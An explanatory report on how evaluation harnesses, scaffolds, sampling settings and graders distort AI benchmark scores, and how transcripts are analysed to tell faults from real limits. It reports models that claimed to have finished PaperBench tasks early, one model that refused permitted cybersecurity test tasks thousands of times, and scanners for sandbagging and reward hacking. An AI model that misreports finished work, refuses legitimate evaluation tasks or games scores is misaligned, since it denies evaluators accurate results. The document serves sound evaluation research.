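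A later experiment, reported in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), had more success. Each prompt explained the best strategy, showed only the current position and asked for one move. On puzzles with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time. Errors at that rate would still ruin a long solution, but taking a majority vote on each move can remove most of them. If a model is wrong 8% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of nine answers is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

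Shojaee and colleagues had also put the solution method in the prompt, but it made no real difference when the model had to write the whole list at once. Short steps did not help in Dellibarda Varela and Su's tests either. Explaining the strategy and asking for single moves may therefore work only together, but the studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has tested every combination on one model.

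Voting is less useful when a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé found this in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, where two groups of coloured pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but larger puzzles had a few that o4-mini got wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces of each colour, it solved 14% of the puzzles one move at a time and 76% with voting. Pushkin and Abbé's own method, which has the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagree, raised the score to 100%.

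The best method also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 generally did better on large puzzles when it could make as many moves as it wanted before starting afresh from the new position. Apple's single-pass test probably understated what reasoning models could do with moderate elicitation, but mainly because it left no way to catch mistakes.

Apple's River Crossing test had a different fault in that some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. In each puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without leaving any actor with other agents when their own agent is absent. Lawsen pointed out that this can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so no change in elicitation could have raised the score on those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, but noted that most of the models had already failed with three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro later solved versions with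 up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

### Token budgets for agents

An agent's budget usually covers a whole run, and it can run out surprisingly fast. In Su and colleagues' simulator, the model received the full history of its moves at every step. If each step adds d tokens to the history and the model rereads all of it each time, then after k steps it has processed

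d × k × (k + 1) / 2 tokens

At 100 tokens per step, the 255 moves of the eight-disc puzzle would take about 3.3 million tokens, while the same solution written as a single list needs 2,550. The step-by-step total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a token budget eight times as large allows only about 2.8 times as many steps.

A budget that suited an older agent can therefore be too small for a newer one that writes more. If the newer model adds 500 tokens per step instead of 100, it will complete fewer than half as many steps before the budget runs out. This does not always lower its score, because it may need fewer steps. Some evaluators count tokens differently, for example by leaving out text the provider has stored from the previous step.

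Giving two models different token budgets can be fair if neither would do much better with more. An evaluator can check this by raising the budget and seeing whether the score changes. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.5 and found almost no effect beyond 8 million tokens. Budgets sized for chat models are more likely than budgets this large to understate what a model can do.

### Why deterministic sampling can cause loops

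A language model gives every possible next token a score z. A setting called temperature, T, determines how strictly the software follows these scores:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a temperature of zero gives greedy decoding, which always picks the top token. The top_p setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability, such as 95%.

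Greedy decoding was a sensible default for chat models because it gives nearly the same answer every time, but it can trap a reasoning model in a loop. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the model tends to assign a high probability to repeating it. If that probability is 90% each time, a model that uses sampling has only a 12% chance of still being in the loop after 20 repetitions. With greedy decoding, it may stay in the loop until it reaches the token limit. Long answers also give the model many more opportunities to fall into a loop than short ones.

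*Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of such loops, gives an example from a variant of Tower of Hanoi. The model writes about how often it has to move each disc, then repeats one long sentence beginning with "Wait" over and over, word for word. Greedy decoding probably caused similar loops in the tests by Ge and colleagues.

DeepSeek warns in its R1 paper that greedy decoding makes long reasoning more repetitive, and it used sampling for its own tests. For the distilled R1 models, it set the temperature to 0.6 and top_p to 0.95, and averaged 64 attempts at each problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues list several other open reasoning models whose developers tested them at temperature zero, including s1.1, LIMO and Oat-Zero.

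Apple's revised paper includes a test of both settings, though for a different purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether random sampling had caused the collapse, so they also ran R1 at temperature zero. In Tower of Hanoi, its accuracy collapsed at eight discs, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling. In Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, it collapsed at four blocks, where it had scored 44.1% with sampling. The researchers correctly conclude that sampling did not cause the collapse. But at temperature zero, repeated attempts at the same puzzle should be almost identical, so each of these results is close to a single trial and could reflect one unlucky mistake as easily as a loop.

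### How much seeds, settings and prompts move a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. These are far smaller than the leading commercial models, which may be more stable. The table gives the main results, mostly for the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. The seed is the number that starts the random sampling, so changing it amounts to rerunning the test.

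| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Seed | Up to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computer hardware | Up to 8 points |
| Test software, R1-Distill-1.5B | None (26.6% in both) |
| Test software, S1.1-7B | 4.5 points (22.2% and 17.7%) |

Much of this comes from the small size of the test, in which each problem is worth 3.3 points. R1-Distill-1.5B's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs on AIME 2024, but only 0.3 on a set of 500 maths problems. The 4.5-point difference between two test programs could also easily be chance. Over three runs of 30 problems with each program, S1.1-7B got 20 of 90 answers right in one and 16 in the other.

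Temperature had a more systematic effect. Higher temperatures generally gave better accuracy but more variation between runs. An evaluator who chose temperature zero for reproducibility would have got a steadier score that was too low. The researchers recommend finding the best temperature and top_p for each model, keeping them fixed across tasks, and averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

The prompt also affected scores. Chat models are designed for prompts in a particular layout, with markers that show where the user's message starts and ends. Models trained to follow instructions did best with this layout and a prompt written for maths problems, and their scores dropped when the researchers removed the layout. Some base models may do better without it, so an evaluator who uses the same layout for every model will probably understate the ability of one kind or the other.

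### How answer extraction fails

Even a correct and complete answer scores zero if the grading program can't find it. Here is an invented example: "A tank holds 40 litres of water. A quarter leaks out, and someone uses half of the rest. What fraction of the water is left?" The correct answer is 3/8. The next table lists correct replies, each with an extractor that marks it wrong.

| How the extractor works | What the model writes | What the extractor finds |
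|---|---|---|
| Takes the last number in the reply | "So 3/8 is left, which is 15 of the 40 litres." | 40 |
| Takes the text after a set phrase and compares it with "3/8" | "The answer is 0.375." | 0.375, which doesn't match |
| Looks for "The answer is" | "3/8" in a box, as in a maths textbook | Nothing |

Answer extraction rules often work well for the models their designers had in mind. They fail when a new model formats its answer differently, such as by putting it in a box or adding a remark after it. Few-shot prompts can hide the problem by showing the model which format to use, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

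An extractor that is too flexible can instead mark wrong answers as correct. If the correct answer is 3/8 and the extractor accepts any "3/8" in the reply, it will give credit even when the final answer is 5/8. The risk grows with the length of the reasoning, which may mention many possible answers. Shojaee and colleagues searched for lists of moves in two formats, removed comments from the lists before checking them, and excluded replies that did not follow the requested format. Excluding those replies avoids counting formatting errors as reasoning failures, but it can make a model look better than it is if the badly formatted replies tend to be wrong.

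Extraction problems have affected major leaderboards. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard compared thousands of freely available models, using tests that included a set of hard maths problems. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, February 2025) described the maths evaluation as having been "broken". Hugging Face had re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, using a new checker it had written called Math-Verify. Comparing a newer model with a leaderboard score from before that date would therefore mix two grading methods. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard.

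### Understated baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

So far, the outdated method has mostly understated progress by lowering the newer model's score. Faulty prompts or answer extraction can also exaggerate progress if they mainly lower the older model's score. This can easily happen when researchers compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to the same model before that training.

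Suppose the original model solves 60% of the maths problems, but the extractor can't read a third of its correct answers, so it scores 40%. Training rewards only answers that the extractor accepts, so the model learns to write them in the right form. It now solves 58% of the problems, and the extractor can read all of its correct answers, so it scores 58%. The researchers would report a gain of 18 percentage points, even though the share of problems the model solves has fallen by 2 points.

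In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue that errors of this kind affected many of the best-known results in the field. They examined seven popular papers, including one that reported gains from random rewards and one that trained a model on a single example. In most, the original model scored well below what its developer or an independent test had reported. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model had in a proper test.

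They suggest that researchers could have got the same gains without any training by asking for the right answer format, extracting answers more reliably, using the recommended temperature and adding a few examples to show the format. So few-shot prompts can still help a base model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models that other groups had trained further from R1-Distill-1.5B, and the results support part of this criticism. They used the same software for all the models and suitable settings for each. They averaged the scores over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500.

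| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before further training | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024. The 95% range, which counts only the variation between runs, is about 3 to 13 points, so at least some of the gain looks real.

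Reinforcement learning also produced clear gains when researchers started from base models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and Oat-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4%. However, Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. These scores can't show how much of Oat-Zero's gain came from better mathematics and how much from learning to present an answer, which a base model has had little training to do.

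The two critical studies are not fully independent, since Ameya Prabhu worked on both. Their figures concern small open models from 2025 and don't imply that reinforcement learning is ineffective in general. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar surprising claims, such as that training works with inaccurate rewards or with only examples of wrong answers. Before accepting such a claim, a reader should check whether the original model's score matches the one its developer published.

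### What newer test software has fixed

Evaluators now have better tools for several of these problems. LightEval, the test program that Hochlehnert and colleagues used, can parse mathematical notation and check whether two expressions are equal, so it should accept both 3/8 and 0.375. The researchers also published their prompts, the models' answers and a container with their whole set-up, so others can run the same software.

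Token limits still need attention. To treat models alike, Hochlehnert and colleagues capped most of them at 32,768 tokens, although some of the DeepSeek models can handle 131,072. That cap was high for 2025, but a fixed cap becomes more restrictive as models reason for longer. Some defaults are lower, such as the 16,000 tokens in OpenHands.

Better maths checkers also do nothing for tests with their own grading code, such as METR's, which had rejected correct answers over stray spaces.

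## How large the scaffold effect is across models and tasks

The cases so far range from no measurable difference to a gain of more than 60 percentage points. This table lists the score under the suspect method first.

| Test and model | Suspect method | Score before and after the change | Who measured it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | METR's own scaffolds | No clear difference | METR | METR had adapted the commercial agents only roughly |
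| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42% → 78% | Nicholas Carlini and the leaderboard team | Claude Code is better software for any model |
| Small code repairs, Grok Code Fast 1 | Edits written as patches | 6.7% → 68.3% | Can Bölük | Patches are harder for every model |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | Deleting reasoning and old messages | 62.7% → 98.6% | ARC Prize | Older models might gain as much |
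| MedQA, o1-preview | Five worked examples | 93.5% → 94.9% | Microsoft | Chance |
| GSM8K, GPT-5 | Constraining instructions | 94.0% → 96.4% | Khan | Misread answers |
| Anthropic's coding tests, Claude 5 models | Most of Claude Code's system prompt | No measurable loss | Anthropic | The tests may have missed a moderate effect |
| GSM8K, WizardMath | Short output limit | 2–12% → 64–81% | A public leaderboard, then the models' developers | Other differences in set-up |

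These cases are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect, because large gaps attract more attention than small ones and most of the cases involve only one or two models. Studies that run several models in several scaffolds are a better guide.

### Five models in three scaffolds

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

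The three scaffolds were ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-executor. In planner-actor-rater, the model writes a plan, acts on it with tools, and then reviews the answer and asks for more work if necessary. In planner-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The scores below are for the harder level, and each gap is the best score minus the worst.

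| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap, harder level | Gap, easier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 4 points |

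These figures exclude 314 attempts spoiled by an error in Anthropic's API, all of them by Claude models in the two scaffolds with a planner. If those attempts count as failures, Opus's gap on the harder level is 14 points instead of 28. The error could occur when web addresses had dropped out of the context, which happens in long runs, so the spoiled attempts were probably on harder questions than average. Excluding them therefore overstates how well the planning scaffolds perform, while counting them all as failures understates it, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

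Starace's first hypothesis was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on the easier level, and Haiku did. The hypothesis was easy to meet, because any of five models could meet it and the gap between the best and worst of three noisy scores is almost never zero. Three equally good scaffolds whose scores each have a random error of 2 points would show an average gap of about 3.4 points, and GPT-5.5's gaps are not much larger.

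The second hypothesis, that stronger models would show smaller gaps, matters most for ageing test methods. On the easier level, the gaps shrink from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus as predicted, but on the harder level Opus has the largest gap. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differs between models, but not in the predicted direction. Starace therefore rejects the hypothesis and concludes that evaluators can't count on the elicitation gap shrinking as models improve.

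However, ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they give the cleanest comparison. On the harder level, their scores differ by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as the hypothesis predicted. Gemini's 11-point difference fits less well. Opus's large gap when ReAct is included may therefore come mostly from the tools. Tools are part of elicitation too, so Starace's warning still holds, but the study gives little evidence that stronger Claude models depend more on how a scaffold organises the work.

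The third hypothesis was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on the harder level but not on the easier one. On the harder level, it beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points with the Claude models. Its gains of 6 points with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5 could be chance. On the easier level, only Sonnet clearly gained. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model's family rather than its strength. METR's preliminary results show the opposite pattern, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 doing better in the multi-stage Triframe. The scaffolds and tasks differ, but a rule such as "Claude models need a planner" evidently doesn't hold across tests.

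The fourth hypothesis was that planner-executor would help most on questions with attached documents. The data supported this in one of ten combinations of model and level and contradicted it in four. The one supporting result disappeared when Starace excluded the spoiled attempts. But only 16 questions had attached documents, and on the harder level Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all such questions correctly with ReAct, so planning could not have helped them there.

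Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A separate planning stage may help a model more when it can't reason before answering, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

### Similar pass rates at very different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which Vats and Golev presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found much smaller differences in accuracy. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of 4 or 5 points. But the results make a gap of 30 points unlikely for these models and harnesses.

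Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose failed mostly because of reasoning errors, OpenHands-SDK failed because it checked its work poorly or ran out of turns, and OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. Vats and Golev saw the same patterns with both models and attribute them to the harnesses. An evaluator who looked only at pass rates would have missed these differences, and one who set a tight token limit might have found much larger gaps in pass rates.

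Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found even larger differences in cost in public results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the strongest cases, switching from the leaderboard's generalist scaffold to one made for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year, so such a switch would lower the price as much as roughly two years of progress.

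They also asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in accuracy. Price and benchmark together accounted for about 52% of it, and adding the identity of the scaffold improved this figure more than adding that of the model. This is weaker evidence for the importance of scaffolds than it seems, because stronger models tend to cost more, so controlling for price leaves less for the model to explain. The result also depends on which scaffolds and models are in the data. For example, a sample with one very poor scaffold and 18 similar models would make scaffolds look decisive.

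The study found two patterns, which were about equally common across the benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, the specialised scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. In the four-run comparison, this would count as better software with little interaction between scaffold and model. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

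Kapoor and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, found that CORE-Agent beat the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench, and that SWE-agent beat the generalist scaffold in 11 of 12 runs on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Scaffolds made for a specific benchmark usually helped the models of 2025, but with Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent later did far worse than Claude Code.

### A change that helped o1 and hurt Claude

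In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked models to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. (Giulio Starace, the lead author, is not the Starace of the GAIA study.) A language model graded the results against detailed checklists that the researchers wrote with the papers' authors.

In the first scaffold, BasicAgent, a model could work for up to 12 hours but could stop at any time. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work in small steps.

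| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 points |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 points |

Claude led o1 by 7.8 points in the first scaffold and trailed it by 8.3 in the second, a swing of 16.1 points. The standard errors of the four scores are all below 1 point, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the swing.

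IterativeAgent removed the option to stop early and also changed the prompts. Claude rarely stopped early, so it had little to gain from the first change, and the new prompts may have disrupted an approach that already worked. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would overtake o1 again in a version of BasicAgent that only removed the option to stop, but they didn't test this. They work at OpenAI and acknowledge that their prompts seem to suit OpenAI's reasoning models better. More time made less difference than the new scaffold, since tripling o1's limit to 36 hours raised its score only to 26.0%.

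### Five scaffolds and the part that luck plays

Another way to measure the effect is to count the tasks that a model solves in at least one of several scaffolds. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, did this for GPT-4o with five open-source scaffolds on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. The researchers treat the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed but another solved as fixable with a better scaffold.

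Part of that difference is run-to-run luck. If a model has a chance p of solving an issue on each attempt, then

P(solved at least once in five attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

Suppose that GPT-4o in the best scaffold always solves 107 of the issues, solves another 80 half the time, and never solves the rest. A single run would solve 107 + 40 = 147 issues on average. Over five independent runs in the same scaffold, each of the 80 would have a 97% chance of being solved at least once, so the runs would together solve about 107 + 77 = 184. The same two totals could therefore arise without any change of scaffold.

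This example is invented, but large differences between repeated runs are common. On CORE-Bench, three runs of GPT-4o in the same scaffold together solved about 40% more tasks than a single run. In *ReCreate*, five different scaffolds together solved only 25% more tasks than the best one alone.

The scaffolds did differ in quality. The other four scaffolds each solved 102 to 119 of the 184 issues and missed the remaining 65 to 82. In the invented example, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 issues, so a shortfall of 28 or more from the best scaffold is too large to be chance. But the count of 37 doesn't show how many issues need a different scaffold and how many need only another attempt. Researchers could find out by running the best scaffold five times and comparing its combined total with 184.

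### What makes an effect large

The effect tends to be largest when a scaffold removes something the model needs and can't get back, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did. Missing information about the test can have a similar effect. Hao and colleagues describe agents that fixed a bug and then committed the change, a normal step in programming. The grader collected only uncommitted changes, so it received empty files and marked their attempts as failures. By contrast, Opus 4.5 still had what it needed in METR's plain scaffold and in a simple shell, and more elaborate software added little.

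Under strict limits, a scaffold that uses more tokens or actions can score lower even if it could solve the same tasks. METR's token budgets were large enough to avoid this, but ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalises every unnecessary action.

A small advantage from a better scaffold can matter more on longer tasks. If one mistake ruins the task, raising the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 99% increases the success rate by a larger factor when there are more steps.

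| Steps in the task | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 points |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 24 points |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 23 points |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 5 points |

The gap is largest for tasks of medium length and shrinks again when the model almost always fails. This may be one reason Opus 4.7 showed a small gap on GAIA's easier questions and a large one on the harder ones. But length alone doesn't produce a gap. Some of METR's tasks take people many hours, and the scaffold still made no clear difference.

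The last row of the table also shows a floor effect, and scores near 100% are subject to a ceiling effect. To allow for both, Gundlach and colleagues convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)) before comparing scaffolds. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. A gap of 1 or 2 points between strong models on an easy benchmark may therefore understate a real difference between scaffolds.

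The evidence that training on a developer's own tools causes large effects is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such training may explain Claude Code's high scores on CORE-Bench, but say their data can't show it. In tests by METR and by Li and colleagues, developers' own scaffolds often didn't beat other scaffolds. The best scaffold can also depend on the model family when neither company made the scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Training may still have contributed, since one family could have been trained on more screenshots or more web-page code than the other.

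### Whether rankings survive

A new scaffold can change every model's score without changing the models' order. A trailing model overtakes a leading one only if its gain from the new scaffold exceeds the leading model's gain by more than the original lead. Models with similar scores can therefore easily swap places, but those far apart should usually keep their order.

In the GAIA study, the leading model on the harder level changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 led in ReAct, Opus 4.7 in planner-actor-rater and Gemini in planner-executor. Sonnet was fourth and Haiku fifth in all three. Opus's lead depends on excluding the spoiled attempts. If they count as failures, GPT-5.5 leads in two scaffolds and Gemini in the third.

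Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the GAIA study, the rankings from any two scaffolds differ in the order of two of the ten pairs of models, so τ is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

In the leaderboard data, Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, mostly survived a change of scaffold. On GAIA, τ was only 0.17, which means that a pair of models had about a 58% chance of keeping its order. On CORE-Bench, the rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated, but the leaderboard lists only four models in Claude Code. Four of their six pairs reverse, and three of those four include Opus 4.1, whose CORE-Agent score was probably lucky.

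*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports more stable rankings. According to Starace, it covers 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. A sample that large probably contains many pairs that are far apart in performance, which raises the agreement between rankings but tells us little about the strongest few models. Chance lowers agreement, because even two runs of the same scaffold would rank some closely matched models differently, so a low τ is partly noise. Gundlach and colleagues don't report τ for repeated runs, which would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

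An old scaffold can therefore often show that a new model is better than a much weaker one, but it can't reliably rank close competitors or measure the size of a lead. Stable rankings also do little to show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, because an outdated scaffold can rank every model correctly and still score them all too low.

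## Telling a badly fitted test from a real limit of the model

When a model scores low, the evaluator needs to know whether the model or the test caused it. The evidence comes from transcripts, the complete logs of what the model and the harness did in each run, and from rerunning tasks with part of the harness changed.

### METR's three kinds of failure

In its 2024 guidelines, METR divides failures into three kinds, which evaluators should handle differently.

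| Kind | Meaning | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on development tasks |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on development tasks and accept what remains |

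A "real" limit also includes failures that a much better scaffold might prevent, if building that scaffold would take a lot of work.

One way to separate the first two kinds is to check whether the errors all go in the same direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a sentence in the prompt might correct this. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use, no single instruction will help, and METR counts this as a real failure.

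METR called its recommendations guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds are natural groups.

Failures are hard to classify when an agent runs out of context. Suppose an agent finds a password early in a task and no longer has it 200 steps later. If someone set a limit too low by mistake, the failure is spurious. If the harness left the password out when it summarised the history, the failure reflects a tradeoff, because longer summaries preserve more facts but fill the context sooner. If the task produces more essential information than any summary could hold, METR would call the failure real.

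Whether a failure counts as a real limit of the model also depends on the tools available at the time. Summarising old messages well once took considerable engineering, but by the time of OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 test it was a setting in the company's API. A failure that once counted as a real limit can therefore later count as the result of a badly fitted test, even if the model hasn't changed.

### A sequence of checks

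The first checks need only the logs of runs that the evaluator already has.

**1. Truncation and parsing.** The evaluator counts runs that ended at a limit, commands the harness could not parse, answers the grader could not read, and provider errors. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent may hit a provider's rate limit and fail silently, which the test then records as a wrong answer. These counts limit how much fixing the faults could raise the score, since a fault that affects 3% of runs can't lower it by more than 3 percentage points.

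**2. Failed transcripts.** Some faults produce no error message. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines 6,390 attempts by nine unnamed models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, which it typically entered with the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

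How much the refusals lowered the score depends on whether they were spread randomly across attempts or concentrated on certain tasks. UK AISI counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Suppose a model solves a task half the time when it tries. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, it still has about a 99% chance of solving the task at least once. If it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, it can solve at most 70% of all tasks.

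**3. Easy tasks.** Success should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. METR treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning sign of poor elicitation. Another warning sign is large variation between runs of the same task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The agent might sometimes be crashing, or a lucky guess might earn a high score.

**4. Basic tool use.** A new model should not be noticeably worse than its predecessor at following instructions or using tools in the right format. A simple measure is the share of the model's messages that contain a tool call. In UK AISI's tests, this share should have been close to 100%, but it was below 75% for three models. The model that kept refusing scored well because it refused through a tool, so an evaluator also has to look at what the calls do.

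**5. Reasoning effort.** The evaluator should first check that the setting works. UK AISI set reasoning to "high", but two of the models used almost no reasoning tokens. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM, a library that connects scaffolds to different models, recognised reasoning models by the names of OpenAI's o-series, so it could not set GPT-5's reasoning effort until its developers updated it. If the setting works but the score still doesn't rise, that alone doesn't indicate a fault, since more effort often did not help in Kapoor and colleagues' tests.

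**6. One change at a time.** The evaluator changes one component of the harness and reruns the failed tasks. The evaluator also reruns them on the unchanged harness, because some failures disappear by chance. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each of 20 tasks that it failed, a rerun with no changes will produce about six successes. Running the previous model on both versions of the harness then shows whether the fault affects the new model more.

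### How language models read transcripts

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search them. Docent, a tool introduced in Transluce's *Analyzing Long Agent Transcripts*, can look for corrupted tasks and scaffold faults as well as the model's own mistakes. In an example from Transluce's current documentation, the user selects 100 transcripts, and a model summarises any mistakes in each one. Docent then groups similar summaries, so the user doesn't have to know in advance which faults to look for.

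Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a similar open-source tool that uses "scanners". A scanner can be a text search or a question to a language model, such as whether a misconfigured environment stopped the agent from completing its task. The answer can be yes or no, a category or a set of fields, and can include an explanation that cites specific messages. METR's *Running Scout Scans* gives a configuration with scanners for broken environments, sandbagging and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

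According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the scanning model receives system messages only if the user changes a setting. By default, it could therefore miss a conflict between the system prompt and the task. Kapoor and colleagues found conflicting instructions on AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark's instructions required a blank answer if agents couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation, which the grader counted as wrong.

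*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a scanner for refusals. The researchers first searched transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed clear refusals because models phrase them differently, especially across generations. A text search written for an older model can therefore become outdated, just as a test prompt can. The researchers then gave a language model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and had it read whole transcripts, since a model may refuse at first and comply later.

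### Measured error rates

Precision is the share of flagged runs that really have the fault, and recall is the share of faulty runs that the scanner flags. A common measure that combines them is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 400 transcripts, the refusal scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 and assigned the right category 99.0% of the time. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the scanning model was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.) But refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and a researcher on the project labelled the transcripts, so these figures don't show how well a scanner would detect a subtle harness fault.

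Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of runs that Docent had flagged and found precision of 0.87, 1.00 and 0.94 on three benchmarks. The samples contained only 31 to 49 runs each, and the researchers did not measure recall. If 200 runs have a fault and a scanner flags 100 runs, 94 of them correctly, its precision is 94%, but it has missed 106 faulty runs.

Finding the step that caused a failure is much harder. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on 311 runs of a text-based game. Other researchers had inserted an error at a known step in each run. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each identified the step in 56–59% of runs. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 found the first error in 54.5% of 55 failures that occurred without an inserted error. The latest models may do better, but an evaluator would have to test them to find out.

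High scores on such tests can also be misleading. In the game transcripts, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these transcripts scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added task-related reasoning to the later steps, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

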